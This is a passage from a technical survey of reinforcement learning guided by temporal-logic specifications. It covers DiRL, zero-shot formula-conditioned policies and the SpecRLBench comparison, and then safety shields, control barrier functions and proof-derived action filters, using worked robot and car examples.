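*Compositional Reinforcement Learning from Logical Specifications* (Jothimurugan, Bansal and colleagues, 2021) addressed this with DiRL, an algorithm that plans over the whole formula and uses reinforcement learning only for the short stretches from one region to the next. DiRL chooses which subgoals to go through, whereas TGPO, described above, chooses a time for each subgoal of an STL formula.

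The formulas are in SPECTRL, a language that Jothimurugan, Alur and Bastani introduced in 2019. It builds tasks in four ways:

- achieve b: the robot reaches a state where b is true.
- φ ensuring b: the robot carries out φ, and b is true at every step along the way.
- φ₁; φ₂: the robot carries out φ₁ and then φ₂.
- φ₁ or φ₂: the robot carries out at least one of the two.

The new delivery task is

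((achieve a or achieve c); achieve b) ensuring n,

where n is true everywhere outside O. As in the original delivery formula, the ban on O ends with the delivery, because an infinite trajectory satisfies a SPECTRL formula if some initial part of it does. The same rule means that SPECTRL can't express an endless patrol or a ban that lasts forever.

A program turns the formula into an abstract graph. Each vertex stands for a region, and each edge stands for a reach-avoid subtask, in which the agent must get from one region to the next without breaking the safety condition. A trajectory satisfies the formula exactly when it follows a path through this graph from the start to a final vertex. The number of vertices grows only in proportion to the length of the formula, whereas the size of a deterministic automaton for LTL can grow doubly exponentially. One reason is that SPECTRL has no "and" between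 tasks. To require visits to ten rooms in any order, the designer has to write out the possible orders, which makes the formula very long.

### Finding the route most likely to succeed

DiRL trains a separate policy for each edge and runs it many times to estimate its success probability p. The best route is the one with the highest product of these probabilities. If each edge is given the length −log p, a higher product means a shorter total length, so the best route is the shortest path through the graph. Dijkstra's algorithm, the standard way to find shortest paths, processes vertices in order of their distance from the start.

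Here are some possible values for the delivery task, using natural logarithms.

| Edge | Success probability | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| start to C | 0.95 | 0.05 |
| start to A | 0.80 | 0.22 |
| C to B | 0 | infinite |
| A to B | 0.90 | 0.11 |

DiRL first trains policies from the start to A and from the start to C. C is nearer, so DiRL next trains a policy from C to B, which never succeeds. A is now the nearest remaining vertex, so DiRL trains a policy from A to B, which completes a route to B with a total cost of 0.33. B is a final vertex, so the search stops and returns the route through A, which succeeds with probability 0.80 × 0.90 = 0.72.

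DiRL can save work by training policies only when its search needs them. If the trip from C to B had succeeded 90% of the time, the route through C would have succeeded with probability of about 0.86. No route through A could exceed 0.80, so DiRL would have stopped without training a policy from A to B.

The order of the search also determines where each policy starts its training. By the time DiRL needs a policy from A to B, it has already trained one that leads to A. It runs the earlier policies, records where they arrive, and trains the next policy from those states. The product of the success probabilities measured from those states is exactly the probability of completing the planned route. It is a lower bound on the probability of satisfying the whole formula, because the robot may also satisfy the formula by accident along a different route.

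Dijkstra's algorithm guarantees the best path only when the edge weights are fixed, but in DiRL the weight of an edge depends on the policy for the edge before it. Suppose one way of entering A succeeds 90% of the time but leaves the robot beside a cluttered aisle, from which it reaches B only half the time, so the overall success rate is 45%. Another way succeeds 80% of the time and leaves the robot with a clear path to B, which it reaches 90% of the time, so the overall rate is 72%. DiRL trains the first policy only to reach A, so that policy will learn to enter by the cluttered aisle.

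DiRL also commits to the same route in every run. If the robot sometimes starts on the west side of the building and sometimes on the east, the best plan might be to go to A from one side and to another pickup room from the other, which DiRL can't represent. Its training relies on restarting the simulator from any state it has seen before, which is rarely possible with a real robot. The alternative is to run the earlier policies from the start each time. If each leg succeeds 90% of the time, only 59% of attempts to train the sixth leg will reach it.

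In 2021, Jothimurugan and colleagues tested DiRL in a simulated 16-room building on five tasks of increasing length, each made of segments with a choice between two corners. None of the baselines, which included reward machines with counterfactual experience, got beyond the second task. DiRL learned good policies for all five, and the number of training steps grew roughly in proportion to the number of edges. It also learned to pick up and place a block with a simulated robot arm. In the building, though, the robot's state was just its position on the floor. Some of DiRL's advantage over the reward machines may have come from restarting in stored states.

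Later work tries to make better use of the graph. *Logical Specifications-guided Dynamic Task Sampling for Reinforcement Learning Agents* (Shukla, Burman and colleagues, 2024) aims to minimize the total number of steps spent learning the subtasks. Ambadkar's thesis summary (2026), also called *Specification-Guided Reinforcement Learning*, presents AutoSpec, which changes the graph when a policy keeps failing. It examines the failed runs, then tightens a predicate, adds a waypoint, splits a starting region or looks for another path. Splitting a region might allow different plans for the west and east sides of the building. Ambadkar reports a proof that the refined specification stays faithful to the original, but this means that it also keeps any mistake in the original formula.

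### Policies that take the formula as input

DiRL needs new training for every edge in a new formula that earlier formulas didn't contain. A robot that receives a different task every morning, perhaps translated from a spoken instruction, would need a policy that can follow new formulas without further training. Researchers call this zero-shot generalization. The usual approach is to train one network on many tasks that use the same propositions and give it a description of the current task as an extra input. The methods differ mainly in what that description contains.

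LTL2Action (Vaezipoor and colleagues, 2021) uses the part of the formula that the robot still has to satisfy, which it works out after every step, as in the construction of the delivery automaton. A graph neural network, which takes a graph as input, encodes the formula's syntax tree. *Zero-Shot Instruction Following in RL via Structured LTL Representations* (2026) points out that the policy then has to learn from experience what "until" and "eventually" mean, and that the method doesn't support endless tasks.

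GCRL-LTL (Qiu, Mao and Zhu, 2023) trains a policy only to reach individual goals. It then uses learned weights to search the automaton for a good sequence of subgoals, which the policy follows. The method resembles DiRL but uses one shared network instead of a separate policy for each edge.

DeepLTL (Jackermeier and Abate, 2025) gives the policy an embedding (a learned encoding) of the whole sequence of remaining subgoals, so it can plan ahead. If two rooms count as A, a policy that knows B comes next can choose the one closer to B, even if the other is nearer to the robot. Training starts with short sequences and moves to longer ones, up to a fixed maximum length.

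RAD-embeddings (Yalcinkaya and colleagues, 2024) trains a network in advance to encode entire automata, and the policy takes this encoding as input. The automata accept or reject finite traces, so they can't represent endless tasks.

### One subgoal at a time

*One Subgoal at a Time* (Guo, Işık and colleagues, 2025) presents GenZ-LTL, which gives the policy much less information. The policy's input describes only the current subgoal, which consists of one set of propositions to make true and a list of those to avoid. For the original delivery task, this is "reach A, avoid O" and later "reach B, avoid O". A program extracts these subgoals from a Büchi automaton by searching for paths that lead into a loop through an accepting state. Training needs only randomly chosen subgoals, not formulas. Because the policy receives one subgoal at a time, a formula with twelve stages is no less familiar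 to it than one with two, and an endless patrol is an unending series of subgoals.

Guo and colleagues reduce the input further. In one of their test environments, a robot moves among coloured zones and has a ring of distance readings for each colour. Once the subgoal is fixed, a zone's colour matters only because it determines whether the robot should reach or avoid the zone. The program therefore passes on two rings, one with the readings for the target colour and one with the smallest reading in each direction over all the colours to avoid. "Reach green, avoid blue" and "reach yellow, avoid magenta" become the same problem, so practice on one helps with the other. Encoding a subgoal with 12 propositions directly would take 12 + 2¹² = 4,108 bits.

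This reduction requires the same kind of sensor reading for every proposition. Coloured zones meet this requirement, but a car's controller can't treat a red light and a cyclist as interchangeable things to avoid.

GenZ-LTL also treats the avoid list as a hard constraint. The other methods give a reward of 1 for reaching a subgoal and −1 for entering a forbidden region, so a policy can accept some risk of the penalty to get the reward. With discounting, a quick but risky route can then have a higher expected return than a slow, safe one, as in the choice between the ramp and the lift.

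To prevent this, GenZ-LTL estimates two quantities for every state. V_r is the expected discounted reward for reaching the target. V_h is the worst safety violation over the rest of the run, and it is positive if the robot enters a forbidden region. Training maximizes V_r subject to V_h ≤ 0 in states where a safe run is possible, and minimizes V_h in all other states. It enforces the constraint with a penalty weight λ that varies from state to state. This is the same idea as the safety estimate in ACQL. Because it depends on learned estimates, it doesn't guarantee safety the way a formal action filter aims to.

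If the automaton allows several subgoals, the program chooses the one with the highest V_r − λV_h. It switches to another if the robot doesn't reach the first within a time limit, which is somewhat longer than any subgoal took at the end of training. The failed attempt doesn't harm the rest of the task if the robot stayed out of the forbidden regions.

But these estimates cover only the current subgoal, so the method is short-sighted in the way DiRL was designed to avoid. In the two-room example, C has the higher chance of success, so the program sends the robot there. The robot then tries to reach B but times out, and the program reports failure because it has no other subgoal to switch to. Guo and colleagues acknowledge that their greedy choice can miss an existing solution. They suggest trying the possible sequences of subgoals one after another if the robot can start again in the same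 environment.

Ignoring later subgoals can also make a controller slower. In tests by Guo and colleagues on four shorter formulas in the zone environment, GenZ-LTL's successful runs took 255 steps on average, against 220 for DeepLTL, but GenZ-LTL succeeded 99% of the time and DeepLTL 91%. On four longer formulas, GenZ-LTL was faster, with 409 steps against 505. Guo and colleagues attribute DeepLTL's slower runs there to its training, which didn't include sequences that long.

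### SpecRLBench

These methods were hard to compare because each paper used its own small set of environments. *SpecRLBench* (Guo, İşik and colleagues, April 2026) provides a common benchmark with 19 environment variants built on three settings: a grid of letters, a floor with coloured zones and a simulated arm with seven joints. The robot on the floor can be a simple point, a car or a four-legged "ant", with distance sensors or a camera, and the zones can move.

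All five methods used the same policy and critic networks, apart from the part that encodes the task, and trained for 15 million steps. The tests included formulas like those in training and longer ones unlike any in training. One of the longer formulas for the zone task requires the robot to

1. reach yellow or green while avoiding magenta,
2. reach blue while still avoiding magenta,
3. reach magenta,
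4. reach green while avoiding blue, and
5. reach yellow.

These are the results for the zone task, averaged over 5 seeds with 100 trajectories per seed. The last two columns divide the failures on unseen formulas into runs that broke a safety condition and runs that reached the 1,000-step limit.

| Method | Input to the policy | Success, familiar formulas | Success, unseen formulas | Violated | Out of time |
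|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LTL2Action | remaining formula | 0.58 | 0.04 | 0.40 | 0.56 |
| GCRL-LTL | subgoals from a search | 0.85 | 0.63 | 0.11 | 0.26 |
| RAD-embeddings | encoded automaton | 0.92 | 0.69 | 0.15 | 0.16 |
| DeepLTL | encoded subgoal sequence | 0.84 | 0.71 | 0.13 | 0.16 |
| GenZ-LTL | current subgoal | 0.98 | 0.96 | 0.01 | 0.03 |

The more of the formula a policy takes in, the more ways a new formula can differ from its training data. LTL2Action, which takes in the whole remaining formula, almost never succeeded on the longer formulas. GenZ-LTL lost only two points, and these formulas were hardly new to its policy, which had already practised every kind of subgoal they contain. The formulas combine familiar propositions in new ways, and Guo and colleagues list propositions that never appeared in training as an open problem.

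GenZ-LTL came first on unseen formulas in the letter grid (0.94) and on the arm (1.00). Second place varied, going to RAD-embeddings in the letter grid (0.79) and to DeepLTL on the arm (0.95).

Small error rates add up over long tasks. A policy that completes each subgoal 98% of the time finishes a sequence of ten only 82% of the time. In the letter grid, GenZ-LTL's success rate also fell as the formulas grew longer and the robot had more letters to avoid, although it had the lowest violation rate of the five.

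For endless tasks, the benchmark counts violations and visits to accepting states. In the zone recurrence tasks, the robot had to visit two colours repeatedly and never enter the other two. GCRL-LTL violated the formula in 46% of runs, DeepLTL in 34% and GenZ-LTL in 4%. GenZ-LTL also visited accepting states most often, 55 times per run compared with 45 for DeepLTL and 30 for GCRL-LTL. Guo and colleagues point out that GCRL-LTL and DeepLTL handle safety with a threshold that is hard to set, because the right value may differ between formulas.

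Even a 4% violation rate is high for a task meant to run forever. If violations are equally likely at any time, about 34% of runs ten times as long would contain at least one.

A controller can also have a low violation rate without doing the task. One group of formulas for the arm requires it to reach a region and stay there. GenZ-LTL had a violation rate of 0.00 on these formulas but averaged 1.00 accepting visits per run, compared with about 8,000 on the zone floor. The other two methods averaged 1.9 and 0.8 with the arm. None of the three methods appears to have learned to keep the arm in place.

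### How far to trust the ranking

*SpecRLBench* ranks GenZ-LTL first, and the same four people created both. They used the official code for every method and published their own, so others can check the results. But they chose the environments, the formulas and the training settings. The benchmark's observations are already divided into a part that depends on the propositions and a part that doesn't, as GenZ-LTL needs in order to reduce its input. Equal training time may also favour GenZ-LTL, because its network has less to learn.

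The scores of competing methods also vary between the group's two papers. On long zone formulas, DeepLTL succeeded 87% of the time in the 2025 paper and 71% in the benchmark, though the two sets of formulas may not be the same. GenZ-LTL succeeded 98% and 96% of the time, so its lead over DeepLTL grew from 11 points to 25. Results from a group that didn't develop either method would be useful.

The unseen set for the zone task contains only five formulas. GenZ-LTL also differs from the other methods in its input, its reduced observations and its treatment of safety, so the comparison can't show why it does better.

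It also leaves out the newest methods. *Zero-Shot Instruction Following in RL via Structured LTL Representations* describes each transition of the automaton by a Boolean formula, such as "a and not o", instead of listing all the sets of propositions that would trigger it. *Semantically Labelled Automata for Multi-Task Reinforcement Learning with LTL Instructions* (2026) presents SemLTL, which labels each automaton state with a description of what remains to be done and gives the policy an encoding of that description. SemLTL computes states only as the robot reaches them, so it builds just a fraction of the automaton, which would help with formulas whose full automaton is too large to construct.

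Coloured zones are also very different from a street or a factory. The benchmark's harder variants give some idea of the effect of more realistic conditions. Success rates fell and violations rose as the robot changed from a point to a car to an ant, when a camera replaced the distance sensors, and when the zones moved.

### Several robots

An LTL formula can cover more than one robot if each proposition names the robot it applies to. For example, F (b₀ ∧ b₁) requires robots 0 and 1 to be in blue zones at the same time. *SpecRLBench* includes such tasks, but none of the methods was designed for them. Guo and colleagues therefore gave each robot a copy of a policy trained for a single robot. A central program chose the shortest path through the automaton for the joint formula, split each subgoal between the robots, and tracked progress.

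| Type of task | GCRL-LTL | DeepLTL | GenZ-LTL |
|---|---|---|---|
| separate tasks for each robot | 0.60 | 0.63 | 0.80 |
| shared tasks | 0.44 | 0.51 | 0.69 |
| a mixture of both | 0.63 | 0.57 | 0.80 |

With one robot, GenZ-LTL succeeded on 98% of familiar zone tasks. If two robots each succeeded 98% of the time, independently of each other, both would succeed 96% of the time, well above the 80% in the first row. The formulas were different, but the gap suggests that running the robots together causes additional failures.

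The tests ignored collisions between robots, though avoiding them would be a basic safety requirement in any real building. The robots also couldn't communicate. Guo and colleagues note that this rules out tasks in which one robot must wait for another to finish part of its work, or all must arrive at exactly the same moment. The shortest path through the automaton may not be the best way to divide the work, because it doesn't account for how far each robot has to travel.

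### Learning what the propositions mean

Like most work in this field, *SpecRLBench* takes correct labels from the simulator. *SemLTL* leaves real robots with unknown labelling functions to future work.

In *Ground-Compose-Reinforce*, Li, Klassen and colleagues (2025) learn the labelling function from data instead. Using a fixed set of recorded trajectories with correct labels for every state, they train a classifier to predict the labels from the robot's observations, such as camera images. A designer can then write any reward machine that uses the same propositions. The machine computes rewards from the classifier's predictions, so the robot can learn the task without access to the true labels. To help when rewards are rare, they also learn a small set of value functions from the recordings and combine them into a value estimate for the new task.

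They tested this in a grid world with image observations and on simulated robot manipulation. They scored the policies with the true labels, so exploiting the classifier's mistakes did not raise a policy's score. The method worked on tasks that required behaviour absent from the recordings, and it did better than methods that learned to interpret whole task descriptions at once. Unlike the formula-conditioned policies, it has to train a policy for each new task, and someone has to label the recordings.

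## Blocking unsafe actions during training and in use

A designer can attach a large penalty to the stairwell O, but the delivery robot learns from the penalty only by falling in. It continues to fall after that because it has to keep exploring, which in deep Q-learning usually means picking a random move on some fraction of its steps. If 10% of its moves are random and one of the four directions leads into O, the robot falls on 2.5% of the steps it takes beside the stairwell, even with perfect value estimates.

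Switching off the random moves after training doesn't guarantee safety either. Koenighofer, Bloem and colleagues (2024), in *Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, note that a learner can still choose unsafe actions when it acts on its best current knowledge. Pranger and Könighofer (2026), in *Easy-to-Use Shielding for Reinforcement Learning*, trained PPO on a grid with slippery tiles beside lava. The agent gained 1 for reaching the goal and lost 1 for slipping into the lava. Its reward became reasonable, but it kept slipping in throughout training.

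Accidents during training matter on a real machine, whereas in a simulator only the failures that remain after training do. Safety estimates learned inside the policy, as in ACQL and GenZ-LTL, can also be wrong, especially early in training.

A shield is a program, separate from the learned policy, that stops the motors from carrying out any action that could lead to a violation.

### Computing a shield

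*Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues, 2017) adapts shields from earlier work on reactive systems for use in reinforcement learning. Before training, the method computes a shield from the safety part of the specification and an abstract model of the environment.

The abstract model lists the possible next states for each state and action. It needs no rewards or probabilities, and it can leave out everything that doesn't affect safety. For a delivery drone that must not hit buildings, Koenighofer and colleagues leave out the temperature and the position of the goal. The model has to be conservative, meaning it must list every next state that can occur in the real environment, though it may also list some that can't.

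A synthesis program then treats control as a game. The robot picks an action, and the environment picks any outcome the model allows. The robot wins if it never enters an unsafe state.

Suppose four cells in a row lead away from the stairwell, with cell 1 next to O. Cells 1 and 2 are on a polished slope, where the robot may slide one cell towards O whatever it tries to do. Cells 3 and 4 are level, so the robot goes where its controller sends it. The program starts with a set containing only the unsafe state and works backwards. In each round, it adds every state in which every action could lead to a state already in the set.

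| Round | State added | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| start | O | unsafe |
| 1 | cell 1 | every action can end in O |
| 2 | cell 2 | every action can end in cell 1 |
| 3 | none | from cell 3 the robot can stay put or move to cell 4 |

The remaining states, cells 3 and 4, form the winning region. In each, the robot has at least one action that keeps it in the region whatever the environment does, so it can stay safe forever. The shield allows exactly the actions whose possible outcomes all lie in the region. In cell 3 it blocks a move to cell 2, although cell 2 is not itself unsafe. Alshiekh and colleagues give the example of a car heading for a cliff, which has to slow down long before it reaches the edge.

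If the model covers everything the environment can do and the run starts in the winning region, the shield prevents any policy, even a badly trained one, from violating the specification. It interferes as little as possible, blocking an action only if the environment could force a violation afterwards. Computing the shield takes time proportional to the size of the model, and Koenighofer and colleagues report shields for environments with billions of states.

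For rules that depend on history, the program plays the game on the product of the model and the task automaton. The original delivery formula bans O only until the parcel arrives, so the shield stops blocking O once the automaton reaches "done". A shield can also enforce deadlines, because they are safety requirements. In another example from Koenighofer and colleagues, a shield for "reach the target within 30 minutes" makes the drone set off while it still has enough time.

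Some specifications have no shield. For example, if the robot starts in cell 2, the environment can always force it into O, so the designer has to weaken the requirement or improve the floor.

### Before or after the policy's choice

A pre-shield gives the policy a list of allowed actions. Some versions of PPO and DQN accept this list as a mask, so the network never selects a blocked action. A post-shield lets the policy choose freely and replaces any unsafe choice. It works with any learning algorithm.

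Post-shields can disturb learning. If the policy proposes a step towards O and the shield makes the robot stay put, the reward that follows is for staying put. Koenighofer and colleagues therefore recommend recording the action the robot actually took. They also suggest using either an action close to the original or the policy's second choice as the replacement, so that the shield doesn't slow exploration more than necessary.

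Either way, the shield should stay in place after training, because a policy does not learn to avoid a blocked action if the action's consequences never occur.

### Accepting a small risk

The game has no probabilities, so a slip that happens once in a million steps counts as much as one that happens every time. Such absolute shields can be far too strict, and may not exist at all if the robot's sensors or brakes sometimes fail. A probabilistic shield uses an MDP, which includes the probability of each outcome, and allows an action if the risk stays below a threshold.

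Suppose the robot slides on the slope with probability 0.01 and otherwise moves as intended. If it always tries to climb back up, its chance of ending in O is about 1% from cell 1 and 0.01% from cell 2. With a threshold of 0.1%, the shield lets it enter cell 2, which the absolute shield forbids, but still keeps it from choosing to enter cell 1.

That calculation assumes that the robot acts as safely as possible after the risky step. But the robot can return to cell 3 and enter cell 2 again, and the shield will allow it each time. After 10,000 trips, the chance that it has fallen is about 64%, although no single decision exceeded the threshold. Koenighofer and colleagues acknowledge this weakness. They often limit the risk calculation to a fixed number of steps, such as the length of a mission, because even very rare events become certain over an endless run. But a time limit alone doesn't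 stop the robot from taking a new risk at every step.

Heck, Macák and colleagues (2026) proved in *Shields to Guarantee Probabilistic Safety in MDPs* that choosing a better threshold cannot fully solve this problem. Suppose the robot ends up in the left or the right corridor with equal probability. Each corridor has a safe route and a shortcut on which the robot crashes 10% of the time, and the specification allows a total crash probability of 5%. A policy that takes the shortcut in only one corridor, whether left or right, meets this limit, but a policy that takes it in both has a crash probability of 10%.

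When the robot is in the left corridor and proposes the shortcut, the correct decision depends on what its policy would have done in the right corridor, which the shield never observes. A shield that allows both shortcuts fails to enforce the limit, and one that blocks either shortcut interferes with an acceptable policy. For every limit strictly between 0 and 1, Heck and colleagues construct an environment in which no shield can both guarantee the limit and avoid interfering with acceptable policies, though the absolute shield does both when the limit is 0.

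They therefore keep the safety guarantee and give up some freedom. Their method starts with a shield that allows only the safest actions. It then goes through the choices a policy made in recorded runs and adds each choice to the shield if the riskiest policy that the enlarged shield would allow still meets the limit. An online version needs no recordings because it updates the shield after each run. Updating the shield during a run would break the guarantee.

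One test used a delivery drone with a policy that did not account for safety. Without a shield, the drone reached an unsafe state in 24% of runs. The older threshold shield in the comparison evaluates each action by how much riskier it is than the safest alternative.

| Shield | Unsafe runs, limit 5% | Choices allowed | Unsafe runs, limit 20% | Choices allowed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| absolute | 0% | 21% | 0% | 21% |
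| threshold on each action | 0.1% | 21% | 24% | 100% |
| new, built during use | 4.9% | 25% | 16.0% | 54% |
| new, built from recordings | 5.0% | 26% | 20.0% | 66% |

At the 20% limit, the threshold shield had no effect. In a power-management task with a limit of 1%, it left the probability of failure at 48%. The new shields met the limit in every test, but they have to keep track of the run so far. They were fast enough for many controllers, making at least 700 decisions per second, including simulation time, and used less than 500 MB of extra memory. The largest model had about 87,000 states, and the method assumes that the model's transition probabilities are correct.

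### Barrier functions for continuous control

A car's speed and position vary continuously, as do its steering and braking. An engineer can divide them into cells and solve the game, but the number of cells grows quickly with each added variable. A control barrier function avoids the grid. It is a function h of the state that is non-negative on a safe set, together with a limit on how fast h may fall. In discrete time, one common condition is

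h(next state) ≥ (1 − κ) · h(current state),

with κ between 0 and 1. If h starts at zero or above and the controller meets this condition at every step, h never becomes negative. The function is a valid barrier only if some available action meets the condition in every safe state.

Suppose a car travels at 20 m/s towards a stationary obstacle 40 m away and can brake at 8 m/s². At speed v its stopping distance is v²/16, so a suitable barrier is

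h = d − v²/16,

where d is the distance to the obstacle. Here h = 40 − 25 = 15 m. With κ = 0.1, h must still be at least 13.5 m after the next 0.1-second step.

| Acceleration (m/s²) | Next distance (m) | Next speed (m/s) | Next h (m) | Passes? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| +2 | 37.99 | 20.2 | 12.49 | no |
| 0 | 38.00 | 20.0 | 13.00 | no |
| −1 | 38.005 | 19.9 | 13.25 | no |
| −2 | 38.01 | 19.8 | 13.51 | yes |

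If the policy outputs +2 m/s², the filter replaces it with the closest acceleration that passes, about −1.97 m/s². For many systems, finding the closest passing action is a quadratic program, an optimization problem that a computer can solve quickly at every step.

The filter blocks the acceleration because h would fall too fast, even though h would remain far above zero and the car could still stop in time after this one step. With κ = 0.5, h would only have to be at least 7.5 m, so the filter would allow +2 m/s². A larger κ makes the filter interfere less now but leads to later and harder braking.

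In this example, some action always passes, because full braking reduces the remaining distance and the stopping distance by the same amount and so keeps h constant. The permitted fall in h shrinks as the car approaches the edge of the safe set, and at h = 0 only full braking passes.

### Barriers combined with temporal logic

A barrier function alone doesn't make a controller complete its task, so Li and Belta, in *Temporal Logic Guided Safe Reinforcement Learning Using Control Barrier Functions* (2019), shaped the reward with a temporal logic formula and used barrier functions to enforce safety during learning. In *A Formal Methods Approach to Interpretable Reinforcement Learning for Robotic Planning* (2019), Li, Serlin and colleagues combined an automaton with barrier functions and demonstrated the method on two robot arms that worked together to make hot dogs.

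The barrier calculation requires a prediction of the next state, which may be uncertain. Cai and Vasile (2021) addressed this in a modular version that splits an LTL task along its automaton and trains separate networks for the parts. They learned how the robot moves using Gaussian processes, statistical models that give both a prediction and a range of uncertainty, and the barrier filter allows for that uncertainty. They reported near-perfect success rates and safety with high probability during training. The safety guarantee depends on the accuracy of the uncertainty range, which rests on assumptions about how smoothly the robot's behaviour varies.

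These methods enforce only the safety part of the task during training. *Shielded Reinforcement Learning Under Dynamic Temporal Logic Constraints* (Yüksel, Buyukkocak and Aksaray, 2026) extends the filter to STL tasks with deadlines and moving targets, such as visiting a charging station mounted on a vehicle. The reward covers a separate aim, such as monitoring an area.

The barrier, h, is the time left before the deadline minus the longest time the trip could take. Suppose a drone has 20 seconds to reach a charger 30 m away. The charger can move at 0.5 m/s, the drone can fly at 3 m/s, and wind can slow it by 0.5 m/s. In the worst case, the drone has to cover 30 + 0.5 × 20 = 40 m at 2.5 m/s, which takes 16 seconds, so h is 4 seconds. The filter leaves the policy's actions unchanged until this spare time falls too fast, then pushes the drone towards the charger. For several targets, the method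 finds a feasible order for visiting them and uses the tightest of the resulting barriers.

In one simulation, an agent had to visit either of two moving chargers at least once in every window of 90 steps. It met the requirement in 99.56% of cases during training. A harder task added two randomly moving targets, each with its own time window and a required stay of 10 steps, and the rate fell to 95.2%. In both tasks the agent earned less reward than one trained without the constraint. The gap was larger in the harder task because the agent spent more of each run on the required visits.

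The failures happened because the filter can relax its condition when the agent isn't fast enough. Yüksel and colleagues prove a bound on the resulting delay and describe most misses as slightly extended deadlines. But the bound depends on how far the filter relaxed the condition, which isn't fixed in advance. A bounded delay also doesn't help a drone whose battery runs out before it reaches the charger. Although Yüksel and colleagues call the learning model-free, the filter assumes that the agent can immediately move in any direction, with known limits on its speed, the disturbance and the targets' speeds. A car can't move sideways, so it would need a different barrier.

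### A filter derived from a proof

*Safe Reinforcement Learning via Formal Methods* (Fulton and Platzer, 2018) derives the filter from a mathematical proof. An engineer describes the machine in differential dynamic logic, which combines a controller's discrete choices with differential equations for the machine's motion between them. The controller's description leaves choices open, such as "brake, or accelerate if there is enough room". The engineer then proves that every permitted sequence of choices is safe.

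*Adaptive Shielding via Parametric Safety Proofs* (Feng, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) describes how to turn such a proof into a filter for actions. A tool called ModelPlex converts the controller in the proof into an executable test, which takes a state and an action and returns "true" exactly when that controller could have taken the action in that state. The learning algorithm may choose only from actions that pass.

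For the car, a filter based on the proof could allow any acceleration after which the car can still stop in time. An acceleration of +2 m/s² leaves 12.49 m to spare, so the filter would allow it, although the barrier with κ = 0.1 blocked it. The proof covers every speed and distance without a grid, and it includes the motion between decisions. An expert has to write the proof, and it applies only to the equations in the model, which may not describe the actual car.

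Fulton and Platzer therefore added a second test that compares the observed motion with the model. While the two agree, the learner takes only actions proven safe. If they disagree, the learner may take other actions, and it sets aside its usual goal and tries to learn a way back to states that the model describes. This fallback is sensible because restricting the learner to actions that are safe only in a wrong model could make things worse. But the safety proof no longer applies during the recovery.

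The second test can also come too late. Suppose a car is travelling at 20 m/s on a wet road, where it can brake at only 5 m/s², and needs all of the 40 m available to stop. The barrier is still calculated using 8 m/s², so it gives a margin of 15 m and requires braking at only about 2 m/s². One step later, the car needs 39.2 m to stop but has 38.01 m, so a collision is unavoidable. A test of the observed motion would not detect the error, because wet tyres can also supply 2 m/s². The error becomes detectable only when the car tries to brake harder than 5 m/s².

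### When nobody knows the model

The wet road illustrates the main objection to every method in this section, which is that their guarantees require a correct model of what affects safety. Engineers often turn to reinforcement learning because they don't have one. The objection is partly answered by the fact that a shield needs much less than a full model. An absolute shield requires only a model of which outcomes are possible for the features that matter to safety. Alshiekh and colleagues accept that some coarse model is unavoidable, since the synthesis program can't otherwise determine when a violation becomes inevitable. Researchers have recently tried to relax this remaining requirement.

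*Adaptive Shielding via Parametric Safety Proofs* leaves unknown quantities as parameters in the proof and narrows their range using data gathered in use. If engineers know only that a car can brake at between 4 and 8 m/s², a safe filter has to assume 4. With an obstacle 40 m away, it would limit the car to 17.9 m/s. If measurements later justify assuming 8, the limit rises to 25.3 m/s. The car stays safe while it learns, but it has to drive more slowly until the range narrows. This safety depends on the equations and the initial range being correct.

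Hamel-De le Court, Badings and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, take a similar approach to the transition probabilities of an MDP. They sample every action in every state of a simulator and compute intervals that very likely contain the true probabilities. They then build the shield on the assumption that an adversary picks the worst values in those intervals.

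If 100 tries of an action produce no accident, a shield that relies on the observed frequency estimates the risk as 0. An exact two-sided 95% confidence interval for the risk extends up to 3.6%. If the intervals for 1,000 possible transitions must all be correct together with 95% confidence, each has to be wider, and the upper limit for this action rises to about 10%. With 10,000 accident-free tries, that limit falls to about 0.1%.

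Their shield also handles risk that builds up over a run. It gives the policy a budget, say a 5% chance of violation, which the policy must divide in advance among the possible next states. In the two-corridor example, the policy could assign 10% to the left corridor and 0% to the right, which averages 5%. It may then take the left shortcut but not the right one. This advance commitment gives the shield information that is missing in the impossibility proof of Heck and colleagues, where shields have access only to the choices made along one run.

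Hamel-De le Court and colleagues prove that every policy that obeys the shield meets the safety limit if the true probabilities lie in the intervals. Under further conditions, the shield also permits policies that earn nearly as much reward as the best safe policy. The result requires a finite set of safety-relevant states. It also requires knowing either which transitions are possible or a minimum probability for every possible transition, as do some of the guarantees for learning from LTL.

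They tested the method on media streaming, a grid world with coloured bombs and Pacman, with between 10 and 20,000 samples per state and action. The robust shields met the required safety probability, while shields based on observed frequencies often failed to when samples were small or moderate. The robust shields led to lower reward when data were scarce, and in a slippery version of Pacman the smallest samples were not enough to build one. Each evaluation used only 15 episodes, so the evidence for safety comes mainly from the theorem. A policy that violates the specification in 10% of episodes would complete 15 without a violation about one time in five.

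The sampling also shifts the problem of safe exploration to the period before the shield exists, when someone has to try every action in every state, including moves towards the stairwell. Sampling in a simulator is harmless, but the guarantee then applies to the simulator's probabilities, and the real floor may be more slippery.

### Repairing a failed assumption

Wider intervals don't help if the model rules out something that can happen. In *Adaptive GR(1)-Specification Repair for Liveness-Preserving Shielding in Reinforcement Learning*, Georgescu, Goodall and colleagues (2025) write the assumptions about the environment as formulas and repair them when an observation contradicts them. They use GR(1), a fragment of LTL for statements of the form "if the environment behaves like this, the controller must behave like that". Computing a controller from a GR(1) specification takes polynomial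 time, while full LTL can take doubly exponential time.

Their shield also protects liveness to some extent by blocking actions after which the environment could make the goal unreachable. In the earlier example with two pickup rooms, this shield would keep the robot from going down the ramp to room C, from which it can't reach B safely. The shield wouldn't make the robot go to B, so the policy would still have to learn the delivery.

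One test case is a mine with a pump. The pump must run after the water gets high, but it must be off after methane appears because running it could cause an explosion. The original specification assumes that high water and methane never occur together. If they do, the two requirements conflict and the shield has no valid action. A monitor detects the broken assumption and pauses normal operation. The repair program first weakens the assumptions to fit what has happened. If no controller can satisfy the requirements under the weaker assumptions, the program weakens the requirements too. In this case, the weakened specification requires pumping only when there is no methane.

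Georgescu and colleagues trained controllers while the assumption held, then tested them in a mine where the assumption could fail. The reward measured a separate goal, and values closer to zero are better.

| Controller | Reward in the test | Runs meeting the repaired requirements |
|---|---|---|
| DQN, no shield | −672 | 0% |
| PPO trained with a safety constraint | −691 | 1% |
| DQN, fixed shield for both rules | −747 | 0% |
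| DQN, shield with repair | −765 | 100% |
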